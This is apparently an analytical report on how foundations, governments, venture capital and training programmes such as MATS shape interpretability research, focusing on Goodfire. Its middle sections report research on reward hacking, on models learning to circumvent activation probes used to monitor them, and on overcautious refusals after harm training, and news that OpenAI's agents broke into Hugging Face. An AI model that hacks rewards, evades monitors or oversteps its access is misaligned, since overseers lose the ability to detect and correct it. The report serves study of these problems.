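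- In September 2024, Atticus Geiger's group got $737,000 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work*. It covered research, course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentorship programme.
- Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, an entry in an online database, dates a $743,500 gift for Christopher Potts's interpretability research at Stanford to April 2025.
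- Open Philanthropy also gave $70,000 to Neel Nanda for independent research.

The public descriptions list a person and a field, with little detail about what the person should find out. A researcher with four years of such support has more freedom than one who answers a detailed call. The funder still steers the field by choosing whom to support. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 online digest of funders, notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, so its calls are only part of how it chooses topics.

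Open Philanthropy also funded MATS, a programme that trains newcomers under experienced mentors. It recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort in late 2022 and $1,240,840 for the fourth in mid-2023, then added $2,641,368 later that year. The site of the donor, Good Ventures, lists another $3,382,029 in June 2024 (*MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*) and $2,321,550 for follow-on projects in March 2025 (*MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*). These grants total about $11.1 million, more than twice as much as the five grants in the list above combined. MATS covers alignment, interpretability and governance, so only part of the money supported interpretability, and the scholars and their mentors decided how much.

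### Did the money come first?

If funders created the interest in these topics, their money should have arrived before the main results. The order differs from topic to topic.

| Topic | Early results | Open Philanthropy's money |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering circuits | Circuits articles, from March 2020 | Call in October 2021, grants in April 2022 |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | Two influential papers in autumn 2023 | No dedicated call; in 2025, a request for alternatives |
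| Steering vectors | Influential papers from August 2023 | Part of a starred area in 2025 |
| More transparent architectures | Scattered, with no clear success | Invitation in 2021, small grant in March 2023, dagger in 2025 |

Grants for circuits research came two years after the circuits articles, and companies had funded the work before the articles appeared. Calls for proposals that mentioned sparse autoencoders and steering also came after those methods had attracted attention. *A genealogy of AI safety* similarly finds that money and research attention often arrive years apart. This timing suggests that foundations did not start these topics.

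Transparent architectures are the exception because funding came early, but the topic did not take off. In 2021 Olah invited designs that would be easier to interpret. Open Philanthropy later gave FAR AI $100,000 for Alex Tamkin's attempt to develop a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Two years after that grant, Open Philanthropy had marked the topic with a dagger to discourage it. A student who chose the topic in 2021 because of a funder's interest could have found the same funder discouraging it before she finished her doctorate.

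Funding sometimes came before particular results within a topic. In September 2023, according to *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Open Philanthropy granted only $116,072 for a postdoctoral post for Sam Marks in Bau's laboratory. The following March, Marks, Bau, Belinkov and others published a method that traces a model's behaviour through sparse autoencoder features and can remove a classifier's reliance on irrelevant information. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was recommending that method to applicants as a way to improve probes, so its grants had helped produce work that shaped its next list of research topics.

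Steering has a similar history. Nina Panickssery worked on steering vectors as a MATS scholar in the summer of 2023, in the cohort that Open Philanthropy had just funded. Her work is one of three examples that the 2025 guide uses to define activation steering. But the grant supported a whole cohort of early-stage researchers, and there is no sign that the funder had steering in mind. Some of the scholars chose the method, and it later became popular.

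These cases look neater than they should because they start from successful papers and leave out grants that produced nothing. Bau was also an established researcher who might have found money for a postdoc elsewhere. Economists have measured how far targeted grants pull biomedical scientists towards new topics. A similar study here would need the proposals that Open Philanthropy turned down and information on what those applicants did next. Without that, the dates suggest only that foundation money mostly enlarged interpretability and steering after others had started them, and that it probably determined who got to do some of the work.

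### Governments and the case for adoption

Governments were funding research on explaining AI decisions before Open Philanthropy issued either call. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. It funded about a dozen teams to make machine learning systems that people could understand and appropriately trust, without much loss of accuracy. Many teams worked on explaining individual decisions, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led to a system's answer. This differed from the reverse-engineering that Olah had in mind. DARPA wanted military staff to know when to rely on a system and when to ignore it.

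The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly argues for funding interpretability because unexplained outputs make advanced AI hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It calls for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and for the next national AI research plan to prioritise these topics. It sets no budget for either.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, makes the argument at greater length. It quotes a national commission's 2021 warning that if AI systems prove unpredictable, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. The memo argues that interpretability could make the systems reliable enough for military and intelligence work, which would help the United States keep its lead. Its examples of what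 interpretability might allow are correcting outdated facts inside a model, removing secrets the model has memorised, and blocking prompts that get around its safeguards. Current methods for correcting facts and removing secrets tend to damage a model's general performance, but a better understanding of its internals might reduce the damage.

Besides research grants, the proposals would have agencies offer prizes and tax credits, and act as first customers for interpretability tools. Agencies would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations to find and fix weaknesses in systems for high-stakes use. When buying AI for such uses, they would favour more interpretable systems, for instance by counting a lack of understanding as a cost. This preference requires a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the fellow concedes may be premature.

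The national research plan is meant for work that industry neglects because it brings no immediate commercial return. If interpretability removes a barrier to adoption, companies that want to sell to the government have a good reason to pay for it themselves, which weakens the case for public money. The case is stronger for basic research whose benefits every company would share, and for tests that companies would rather not publish. Tax credits are harder to justify because they might reward firms for work they already planned.

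The memo also depends on advice from the field it would benefit. The fellow thanks Lee Sharkey, first author on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and two other interpretability researchers, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, for ideas and comments. Few other people could have checked the technical claims, but this means a small group of specialists has advised both a foundation and a proposal for federal spending.

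Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million) and offered grants of up to £1 million. The project's research agenda included interpretability alongside subjects such as computational complexity, game theory and cognitive science, which made it more open to theorists than Open Philanthropy's list. The money was not purely public, since the partners included Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

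### Dependence on a few donors

This public funding is small beside private philanthropy, most of which comes from one source. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 through 226 public grants, nearly three quarters of the total. The next largest funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. These estimates are rough and count some money twice because funders give to one another. MATS puts the amount that went through Coefficient Giving's technical safety team at more than $150 million.

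With so much money held by one funder, a dagger beside a topic in Open Philanthropy's list can discourage researchers more than a rejection from one of twenty agencies would. A researcher whose topic has a dagger may not find another funder of similar size, and she may give up the topic without applying to anyone. The field can then adopt the judgement of a few dozen staff, including their mistakes. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and Open Philanthropy warned its readers about the bias in its list.

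Concentrated funding also has advantages. A dominant funder can demand that everyone compare steering with prompting, and researchers will do it. Twenty small funders with their own preferred topics might never impose such a standard. How much of a problem concentration is therefore depends on whether the large funder is better informed than the alternatives and whether it changes its mind when it is wrong. The move from Olah's ambitious programme in 2021 to demands for practical comparisons in 2025 suggests that the large funder does revise its views, at least within interpretability.

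People who worry about this dependence usually want more independent donors, more grantmakers who use their own judgement, and more public money. The first two are growing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $35 million in 2025, and Tallinn's priorities include efforts to restrict AI. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, supports work on cooperation between advanced AI systems, which the companies' safety papers have barely covered. The platform Manifund lets individual grantmakers make their own funding decisions, often within days. The amounts are modest, but they can be enough to pay a theorist's salary for a year.

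Some new funding still goes to interpretability. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a pilot programme at Schmidt Sciences, the foundation for which Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review. The programme offers between $300,000 and $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. Open Philanthropy had also been particularly interested in probes that could detect lies. The two funders may have chosen the same topic because it matters, or because they consulted the same people.

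According to the digest's projections for 2026, Coefficient Giving will spend about $1 billion, while its share of the total falls to a little over half. Longview may direct $350 million. The next largest sum, an estimated $250 million, would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which spent nothing on AI safety in 2025. This money would make researchers less dependent on Coefficient Giving. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the second-largest foundation budget in the field would depend on the value of an AI company.

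## Interpretability as a venture-funded business

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and earn most of their money from the few that become very valuable. A fund that backs interpretability needs it to become a product with many paying customers, while foundations do not ask this of the people they support. Goodfire, the San Francisco start-up behind *Intentional design*, is the clearest example of how this affects a research agenda. It has raised money three times and has described its aim a little differently each time.

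| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Goodfire's aim, in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | To help developers "understand, edit, and debug" AI models |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | To make neural networks easy to "understand, design, and fix" |
| February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital | To "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it" |

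Goodfire announced all three rounds itself. They total $207 million, about five times what Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call. Only part of that sum funds research, since Goodfire also has to pay for engineers, computing and sales.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, the same month Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In the funding announcement, carried by the news site SVDaily, he called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black boxes into systems that people can understand and steer. Anthropic contributed only $1 million, or 2% of the round, according to a Chinese news report of November 2026, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. An investment that small gives Anthropic very little control, so it is better evidence of what Amodei wanted to encourage than of who directs Goodfire.

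### From editing models to designing them

In 2024 Goodfire presented its product as a way to look inside a finished model and change it directly, which it compared to brain surgery. It said that giving customers controls for steering the model's output could spare them expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. To show that businesses needed this, it cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad result from unintended model behaviour. Goodfire also called itself a public benefit corporation, which commits to a public purpose alongside profit, and said it aimed to reduce catastrophic risks.

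By April 2025, Goodfire had replaced the word "edit" with "design". It planned to spend part of its new funding on Ember, a platform that gives customers access to a model's internal features. Goodfire told customers they could use Ember to discover knowledge hidden in a model, shape its behaviour and improve its performance. Improving performance is capabilities research, and Goodfire advertised it openly.

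In February 2026, PR Newswire carried a headline about designing models with interpretability. Goodfire now called its platform a "model design environment", according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). One part of the platform maps how a model learns during training, so that developers can find flaws and improve the results, and another monitors models already in use. In a podcast interview that month, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's staff said their longer-term goal was for experts to give a model its goals and constraints directly, whereas developers today mostly put data in and take weights out.

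Goodfire's blog titles show the same progression. In November 2024 the company wrote about steering with features, and in January 2025 it released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models. During 2025 it announced partnerships in materials science and genomic medicine. Its main opinion piece of February 2026 was "Intentionally Designing the Future of AI".

Goodfire's goal has changed little. It had already promised control over models in the 2024 announcement, and the goal on its website, AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software, is close to the original wording. But Goodfire has moved from steering, which acts on a finished model, to design, which acts on training.

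Customer demand is one likely reason for Goodfire's shift from steering to training. Steering competes with prompting, which costs a customer almost nothing to try. Training is expensive and its mistakes are hard to repair, so a tool that improves it could sell for much more. Goodfire's researchers may also have found steering less reliable than they had hoped. McGrath, the company's chief scientist, who founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, may simply have found model design more interesting. We can't tell from the announcements which of these reasons mattered, but all of them lead away from understanding a model for its own sake.

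Unlike the large AI companies, Goodfire also has an incentive to grow the field, because it publishes its research freely but rents out its tools. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, told TIME, "The more people are doing interpretability, the more people will use our platform." Goodfire started a fellowship programme for interpretability researchers in October 2025 and has posted guest lectures it gave at Stanford. If the field grows partly because a supplier benefits from its growth, some of that growth is evidence of demand, even when the researchers are only following their curiosity.

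### Monitoring agents with probes

AI agents can take actions, such as opening files and running programs, as well as answer questions. A company that lets an agent work unsupervised needs a way to notice when the agent does something forbidden. It could have a second language model read everything the agent does, but if the second model is as capable as the first, this roughly doubles the cost. A probe is far cheaper because it reads activations the agent has already computed and adds only a small calculation at one layer.

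Probes also make mistakes, and how much those matter depends on how rare the bad behaviour is. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire paper, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones in a simple test. The probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.98, which is the average of the share of forbidden actions it flagged and the share of permitted actions it did not flag.

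Suppose that a probe flags 98% of forbidden actions and correctly passes 98% of permitted ones, and that an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are forbidden. The probe flags 98 of the forbidden actions and 1,998 of the permitted ones, so about nineteen out of twenty alarms are false. No human team would put up with that for long, but a company could send only the 2,096 flagged actions to a second language model. If checking an action costs as much as the action itself, this adds about 2% to the bill, compared with 100% for checking every action. The two forbidden actions that the probe missed would go unchecked.

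Results with real agents would probably be worse than in this example, because probes tend to become less accurate when inputs differ from their training data. The probe was tested on new attempts at the same task, whereas a commercial agent gets new tasks every day. Goodfire told SiliconANGLE that it had halved a model's hallucinations, or confident falsehoods, in one recent project, but that result is self-reported.

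It is also unclear how much customers will pay for monitoring. A basic probe is simple to build, and Anthropic already uses its own to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, as Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. The largest AI companies have the staff and access to do this themselves, so Goodfire has to offer them something harder to copy. It announced a candidate on 5 November 2026.

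### Rewarding a model for how it reached the answer

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, regardless of how it succeeded. If cheating works, training makes cheating more common, which researchers call reward hacking. Fel and colleagues' method, Mechanistic Shaping, uses a signal from the model's activations to reduce the reward when the model appears to be cheating.

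The main test used Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available language model with 9 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equaled a target, but the prompt gave only a range containing the target. The target was also in a file that the model had been told not to open. Success on the first try earned a reward of 1, success on the second earned 0.9, and failure earned nothing. The model could earn the full reward without opening the file, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

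For each attempt, the probe's highest reading became a score showing how far the attempt stood above or below the average of its group of 32. Training then subtracted 0.4 times that score from the reward. Suppose one attempt opens the file, succeeds at once and scores 1.5. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.4. An honest attempt that needs two tries and scores −0.5 gains 0.2, so its reward rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Honest work now pays better even though it took longer. (The penalty shrinks when the rewards in a group vary less than they did at the start, which this example ignores.)

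With ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates to the model, and honest solutions disappeared. With the probe's penalty, almost no attempts opened the file after about ten updates, and by the end of training 96% to 98% of attempts were honest solutions. Subtracting a score based on a random direction in the activations had no effect. Removing the cheating attempts from the training data worked in only one of three runs.

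Fel and colleagues then gave the models chess puzzles, a task they had not trained them on, with another forbidden file that contained the best move. The ordinarily trained model opened the file in 99% of puzzles, up from 30% before any training. The models trained with the penalty opened it in at most 0.4% and solved 48% to 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 26% for the original model. However, both tasks offered the same temptation, a file with the answer in it.

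Another version of the method penalizes a model for relying on a concept but leaves it free to represent that concept. Fel and colleagues give the example of hiring software that may register an applicant's gender but must not base its decision on it. Amodei's mortgage lender needs the same kind of assurance, so a market for this version is easy to imagine. The experiments included bird photographs, chest X-rays and language models that agree too readily with their users, but no job applicants or loans.

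The last of these, flattery, is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, because people tend to prefer flattering answers and training on their preferences encourages flattery. Fewer than 1% of the training examples looked flattering, and filtering them out barely helped. Penalising the model for relying on the concept of flattery kept flattery from increasing and preserved most of the model's gains from the same data. This method worked on models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

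The method can also overshoot. When Fel and colleagues used it to discourage harmful answers in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, a harm score fell from about 0.70 to 0.01. But the models then refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from about 2% before training. After much longer training, their answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but which customers would also notice.

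Goodfire has not shown that any of this works on the largest models. Booth estimates that the models in these tests are roughly one three-hundredth the size of the most advanced systems. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes extracting activations from a trillion-parameter model. That model is about 30 times as large as the largest one in the training experiments, but reading activations is much easier than training with them. Fel expects concepts to be easier to read in larger models, but larger models also have more room to represent a concept in ways the probe does not read.

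### Can a model learn to evade the probe?

Many safety researchers think developers should never train a model against the tools they use to inspect it, and Booth calls such training taboo among some researchers. If a probe detects an activation pattern that goes along with cheating and training penalises that pattern, the model can either stop cheating or keep cheating with activations that no longer show it. The reward is the same either way. In the second case, the developers can no longer see the cheating and may believe they have eliminated it.

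Evidence supports the worry. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple probes became easy to evade as the model's answers grew longer during training. The researchers switched to a more elaborate probe that handled longer answers better. Fel and colleagues also found the problem in their own work. They call it "circumvention" and avoid saying that a model hides anything, because training reinforces whatever improves the reward, without any intention to conceal.

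They reply that much depends on how training uses the probe's reading. Training can treat the reading as a fixed number attached to each attempt, which makes attempts with bad readings less common. Or it can adjust the activations so that the same attempt would get a better reading. The second procedure makes it easier for the model to evade the probe, since the easiest way to improve a reading may be to change the activations rather than the behavior. In the file experiment, this procedure cut the original probe's balanced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. When the reading was only subtracted from the reward, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

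Even after the bad case, a newly trained probe recovered an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98, so the information was still in the activations, but in a different direction. The harmfulness experiment was similar but more alarming. After 400 updates with the riskier procedure, the original probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones, so anyone still relying on it would have been worse off than with no probe. A new probe worked about as well as the original had at the start.

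These figures may not convince a skeptic, because training a new probe requires correctly labelled examples. Labelling was trivial in the file experiment because the researchers could see which attempts had opened the file. The behaviours that worry safety researchers most are those nobody can label reliably, such as a plan to deceive that has not yet produced any visible action. If the old probe failed on one of these, there might be no way to train its replacement, or even to notice that it had failed.

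Frequent retraining does not fully solve the problem either. Fel and colleagues built a very small network and repeatedly found and removed the unwanted concept. When they did this at long intervals, the concept came back in a new direction that an ordinary probe could read. When they did it every ten steps or fewer, the concept came back as a pattern that an ordinary probe could not read at all, although a more complex probe read it almost perfectly. The network kept using the concept and remained almost as accurate as it would have been without the removals.

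Fel and colleagues treat these failures as a reason for careful measurement. They argue that a suitable probe can detect each kind of circumvention they observed, and that developers already put pressure on models to evade monitoring when they adjust rewards after seeing a model cheat. But they do not claim to have found every kind of circumvention, and they leave open whether the good results will hold in the largest training runs. Both points seem right. The evidence supports using the method in experiments where cheating can be checked independently, but it is too thin for a developer to rely on the same probe for both training and catching dangerous behaviour.

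This matters commercially because Goodfire offers both services. A customer who trains against a probe will need new probes for monitoring, which could bring Goodfire repeat business or could mean that one of its products undermines the other. Goodfire has a reason to find the two compatible, and everyone named on the paper works there or wrote it under the company's name. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, whom Booth quotes saying the method "could be a breakthrough", is more independent, though Fel and colleagues thank her for comments on the manuscript, so she already knew the work. She also doubted whether the improvements would always justify the human effort of identifying and interpreting a model's internal patterns. Booth discloses that TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Goodfire.

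### OpenAI's offer and its agreement with Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was investigating why its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the investigation, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. IT之家 reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement.

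The two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought staying independent and selling to several AI developers could be worth more in the long run. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata had praised Goodfire in its 2024 funding announcement, which presented him as an outside expert.

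These details come from press reports, and the price was suggested but never paid. If the reports are roughly accurate, interpretability's commercial prospects have changed since 2024, when Delaney and colleagues described its gains for AI companies as only indirect and uncertain. A developer whose agents have attacked another company urgently needs people who can explain why. Because a safety failure created the demand in this case, the work is hard to classify as serving either safety or profit.

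On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed contracts with Goodfire and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, models saved at different points in training, and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use their own platform to examine models during training. Goodfire calls this "model forensics" and hopes to find problems that ordinary monitoring misses.

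Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Apollo's terms are more specific. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. This makes it easier for the public to judge Apollo's independence than Goodfire's.

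Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI on his blog thezvi, wrote that Goodfire's part looked a lot like "contract work for OpenAI". He was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability, but he did not think the four agreements fulfilled Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access for independent evaluators. He objected that the new arrangements were short pilots, that assessors could not read the company's internal Slack messages, and that none of them would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. They had worked on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they knew the subject well and also had a grievance.

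OpenAI linked the assessments to a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. In an earlier post on external testing, OpenAI said that outside assessors protect a company against confirming its own beliefs. Goodfire can provide that protection even if most of its findings stay private, but the agreement does much less to give the public an independent view of OpenAI.

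Goodfire's business makes its position more awkward. OpenAI is a potential customer and, if the reports are right, recently wanted to buy the company. Goodfire could lose sales by criticising OpenAI harshly in public, but a finding that OpenAI's models need better internal monitoring would help sell Goodfire's tools. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, also owns a small stake in Goodfire. But Goodfire wants to sell to several developers, and a reputation for telling one of them what it wanted to hear would hurt sales to the others. Financial auditors face similar pressures, but they have legal duties and professional standards that do not yet exist for interpretability.

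### Whether Goodfire is an exception

Other start-ups besides Goodfire have tried different ways to make money from interpretability. Conjecture was founded in London in 2022 with venture capital. Its researchers, including Lee Sharkey, did some of the early work on sparse autoencoders before the company concentrated on other approaches to safe AI. Guide Labs builds language models designed to be interpretable from the start. Private investors can thus fund continued work on transparent architectures, which Open Philanthropy had come to discourage. Resect AI is another start-up in the field.

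Goodfire stands out for its size. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for a venture firm, called it the leading interpretability company in 2025, before its valuation passed $1 billion. That is an investor's opinion, but the funding since then supports it. One large success is weak evidence of how easily other interpretability companies can raise money, since venture funds expect most of their investments to fail.

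Some of Goodfire's nearest competitors, such as METR and Transluce, are non-profits with no investors. Both signed agreements with OpenAI on the same day as Goodfire. They do not need a product that will repay $207 million, so they can study questions that no customer would pay for, though they still depend on donors and on the companies that give them access. The reported $5 billion offer will probably draw more people towards Goodfire's business model, even though no sale took place, because it gives investors and ambitious researchers an idea of what such a company could be worth.

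## Training programmes, jobs and publications

Newcomers can start learning interpretability without funding from Goodfire. In September 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, updated a free guide for people teaching themselves the subject. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, which means writing a small language model from scratch and working through ARENA, a free set of coding tutorials. He then suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by sprints of one to two weeks. A successful sprint can grow into a full project. He warns academically inclined people in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code.

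One of his exercises is to make a steering vector for happiness, using the same method as the film-review example. The learner gets a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, steers GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, and asks another model to rate how happy the resulting text sounds. A free online notebook is enough to start.

Nanda calls good public work the best credential for jobs, doctoral places and finding a mentor. Many learners then apply to fellowships. The best documented is MATS, the mentoring programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers twelve weeks with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical topics. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers.

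Nanda selects his own MATS scholars. For the winter of 2023–24 he asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him how far they got. He took thirty into a remote training phase, and ten of them went on to do research with him in person. Nanda reports in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* that in one cohort he also helped eight to ten people who went no further than the training phase write papers based on their short projects.

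About three quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months, then look for a job at a company or non-profit, start or resume a PhD, or set up something of their own. MATS counted more than 200 alumni at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. MATS now tells new applicants that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. For those who finished before 2025, it gave a figure of 80%, and said that 10% had co-founded a safety start-up that is still active. The lower figure need not mean that outcomes are getting worse, because it includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find a post.

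These totals do not show how many alumni went to companies, and the 2025 alumni survey is almost no help. In the most recent cohort it covers, 94% of respondents reported working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap heavily. Only 123 people answered, and MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

### How many scholars work on interpretability

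| Cohort | What MATS counted | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 scholars | 44% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 scholars | 23% |
| Summer 2026 | 34 research groups open to experimental applicants, without Nanda's | 24% |

It is harder to tell how much of the work in newer MATS cohorts is interpretability, because MATS now sorts applicants into seven tracks, none of which has interpretability in its name. Most of the interpretability work falls under a broad track called Empirical.

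The fall between the first two rows was deliberate. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, reported that just over half of the talks at the end of that programme featured interpretability, and that mechanistic interpretability accounted for 37%. They thought this was too much and planned to shift places towards evaluations, control research and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The programme had about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so they knew that their choice of mentors could change what the whole field works on.

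A year later, MATS carried out its plan when it chose mentors for winter 2024–25. Interpretability was the most common subject among applicants, with 24, but MATS accepted only seven of them (29%), compared with half of the applicants in all other subjects. Its advisers were hardly hostile to interpretability, since six of the twelve worked on some kind of it. The pressure towards the topic that year therefore came from researchers who wanted to supervise it, rather than from the programme.

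The shares are therefore weaker evidence of what newcomers want than they seem. MATS picks mentors before it picks scholars, and scholars work on what their mentors work on. In the comments on the retrospective, a critic who works in AI policy made this point about the whole programme and contrasted MATS with the ERA fellowship, where two thirds of fellows were going to work on governance. MATS staff answered that they could only offer the mentors they could find. In 2023 they had approached seven governance researchers, and one was interested.

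Applications are a better guide to what newcomers want. In summer 2026, about 800 MATS applicants got far enough to choose research groups. According to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned statistical analysis, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability groups, or about 76 per group. The thirteen control and oversight groups drew about 48 each. Mentors ranked 6.8% of the interpretability applicants as people they would like to take, against 9.4% for control and oversight. Interpretability was harder to get into even excluding Nanda's group.

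But 699 people also applied to groups that test models for dangerous capabilities, and 627 to control and oversight. A typical applicant must have applied in at least two of these areas. Some were surely just improving their odds. Still, the applicants as a group do not seem to be interested only in interpretability, which matters for explaining why they choose it.

### The career-capital argument

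In the discussion of plex's rocket analogy, one participant suggested a commercial motive different from the one in the post, which is that young researchers choose interpretability because it prepares them for an ordinary machine learning job better than other kinds of alignment research do. This explanation does not require companies to profit from interpretability findings.

The skills, contacts and credentials that researchers gain are called career capital. Interpretability provides more of it than theoretical work does, in a form that machine learning employers know how to judge. Interpretability researchers whose safety plans fail, or who cannot get a grant, can still earn a very good salary. Among people equally drawn to interpretability and to the theory of agency, more will therefore choose interpretability. Some of them later become mentors and take on scholars of their own, so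 interpretability's early advantage can grow.

Some evidence suggests that scholars think about careers in this way. When MATS asked its 2023–24 cohort which organisations should attend a career fair, the three most popular were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the end of the programme, more than 60% named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in safety, the most common answer. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, while stronger résumés, professional connections and mentors' references were mentioned 75 times in total. MATS also addresses these concerns in its advertising. *Summer 2026* describes a group of mentors whose scholars usually become first or joint first author of a paper and often move on to places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI.

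None of this is specific to interpretability. Scholars who work on control or evaluations also want papers and jobs, and the mentors in that advertisement cover many topics. Career capital favours interpretability in particular only if interpretability leads to better jobs than those other topics do, and MATS has not published outcomes by topic. The argument that career capital favours interpretability over pure theory is more convincing, though a fair number of people are still willing to do theory. Of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, 687 ticked the theory track, usually alongside others.

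The argument also depends on interpretability being a safe career choice, and not all newcomers think it is. One recent graduate with programming experience, replying to an article that encouraged people to take up the subject, worried that it was too niche to help him get a technical job later. He had noticed that employers tended to ask for engineering experience even for entry-level interpretability jobs, which new graduates lack, and wondered whether he should work as an engineer first to gain it.

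### Two replies

One reply is that this reverses cause and effect. People who already like machine learning, or already work in it, look for safety research that uses what they know and end up in interpretability. They would have had good job prospects anyway.

The figures on what scholars would have done without MATS give this some support. In the 2023–24 cohort, 21% said they would have been working at a technology company outside alignment, and one described a day job as a machine learning research engineer. Such a person does not need an interpretability project to become employable. The stipend does not seem to have been the main attraction either. MATS paid about $4,800 a month that winter, but past participants said on average that they would have come for $2,160, and 35% would have come for nothing. However, these answers come only from people who accepted a place, and they were given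 in hindsight. Willingness to accept a low stipend is also consistent with hoping for a high salary later.

In MATS data from summer 2026, mathematics scores best predicted whether an interpretability group would want an applicant, followed by research skill. Scores for machine learning engineering and software engineering mattered little for these groups, though software engineering counted for more in control and oversight. Interpretability mentors therefore seem to want mathematicians more than engineers, which fits poorly with the idea that the topic mainly sorts people into engineering careers. The data don't show what scholars learn during the programme. These estimates are only suggestive, because they are based on about 325 applicants and one written conclusion in the analysis contradicts its own table.

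The participant who made the career-capital argument also suggested that Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsor mentoring and junior posts in interpretability partly because some of those recruits will later work on capabilities. The safety researcher quoted earlier on the value of commercial incentives doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind thought of interpretability hires as future capabilities staff, or that the company paid for Nanda's mentoring on that basis. He found the motive more plausible for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team. The first participant replied with a weaker claim, that Google DeepMind would be less happy to let employees spend time mentoring if the results did not impress machine learning researchers.

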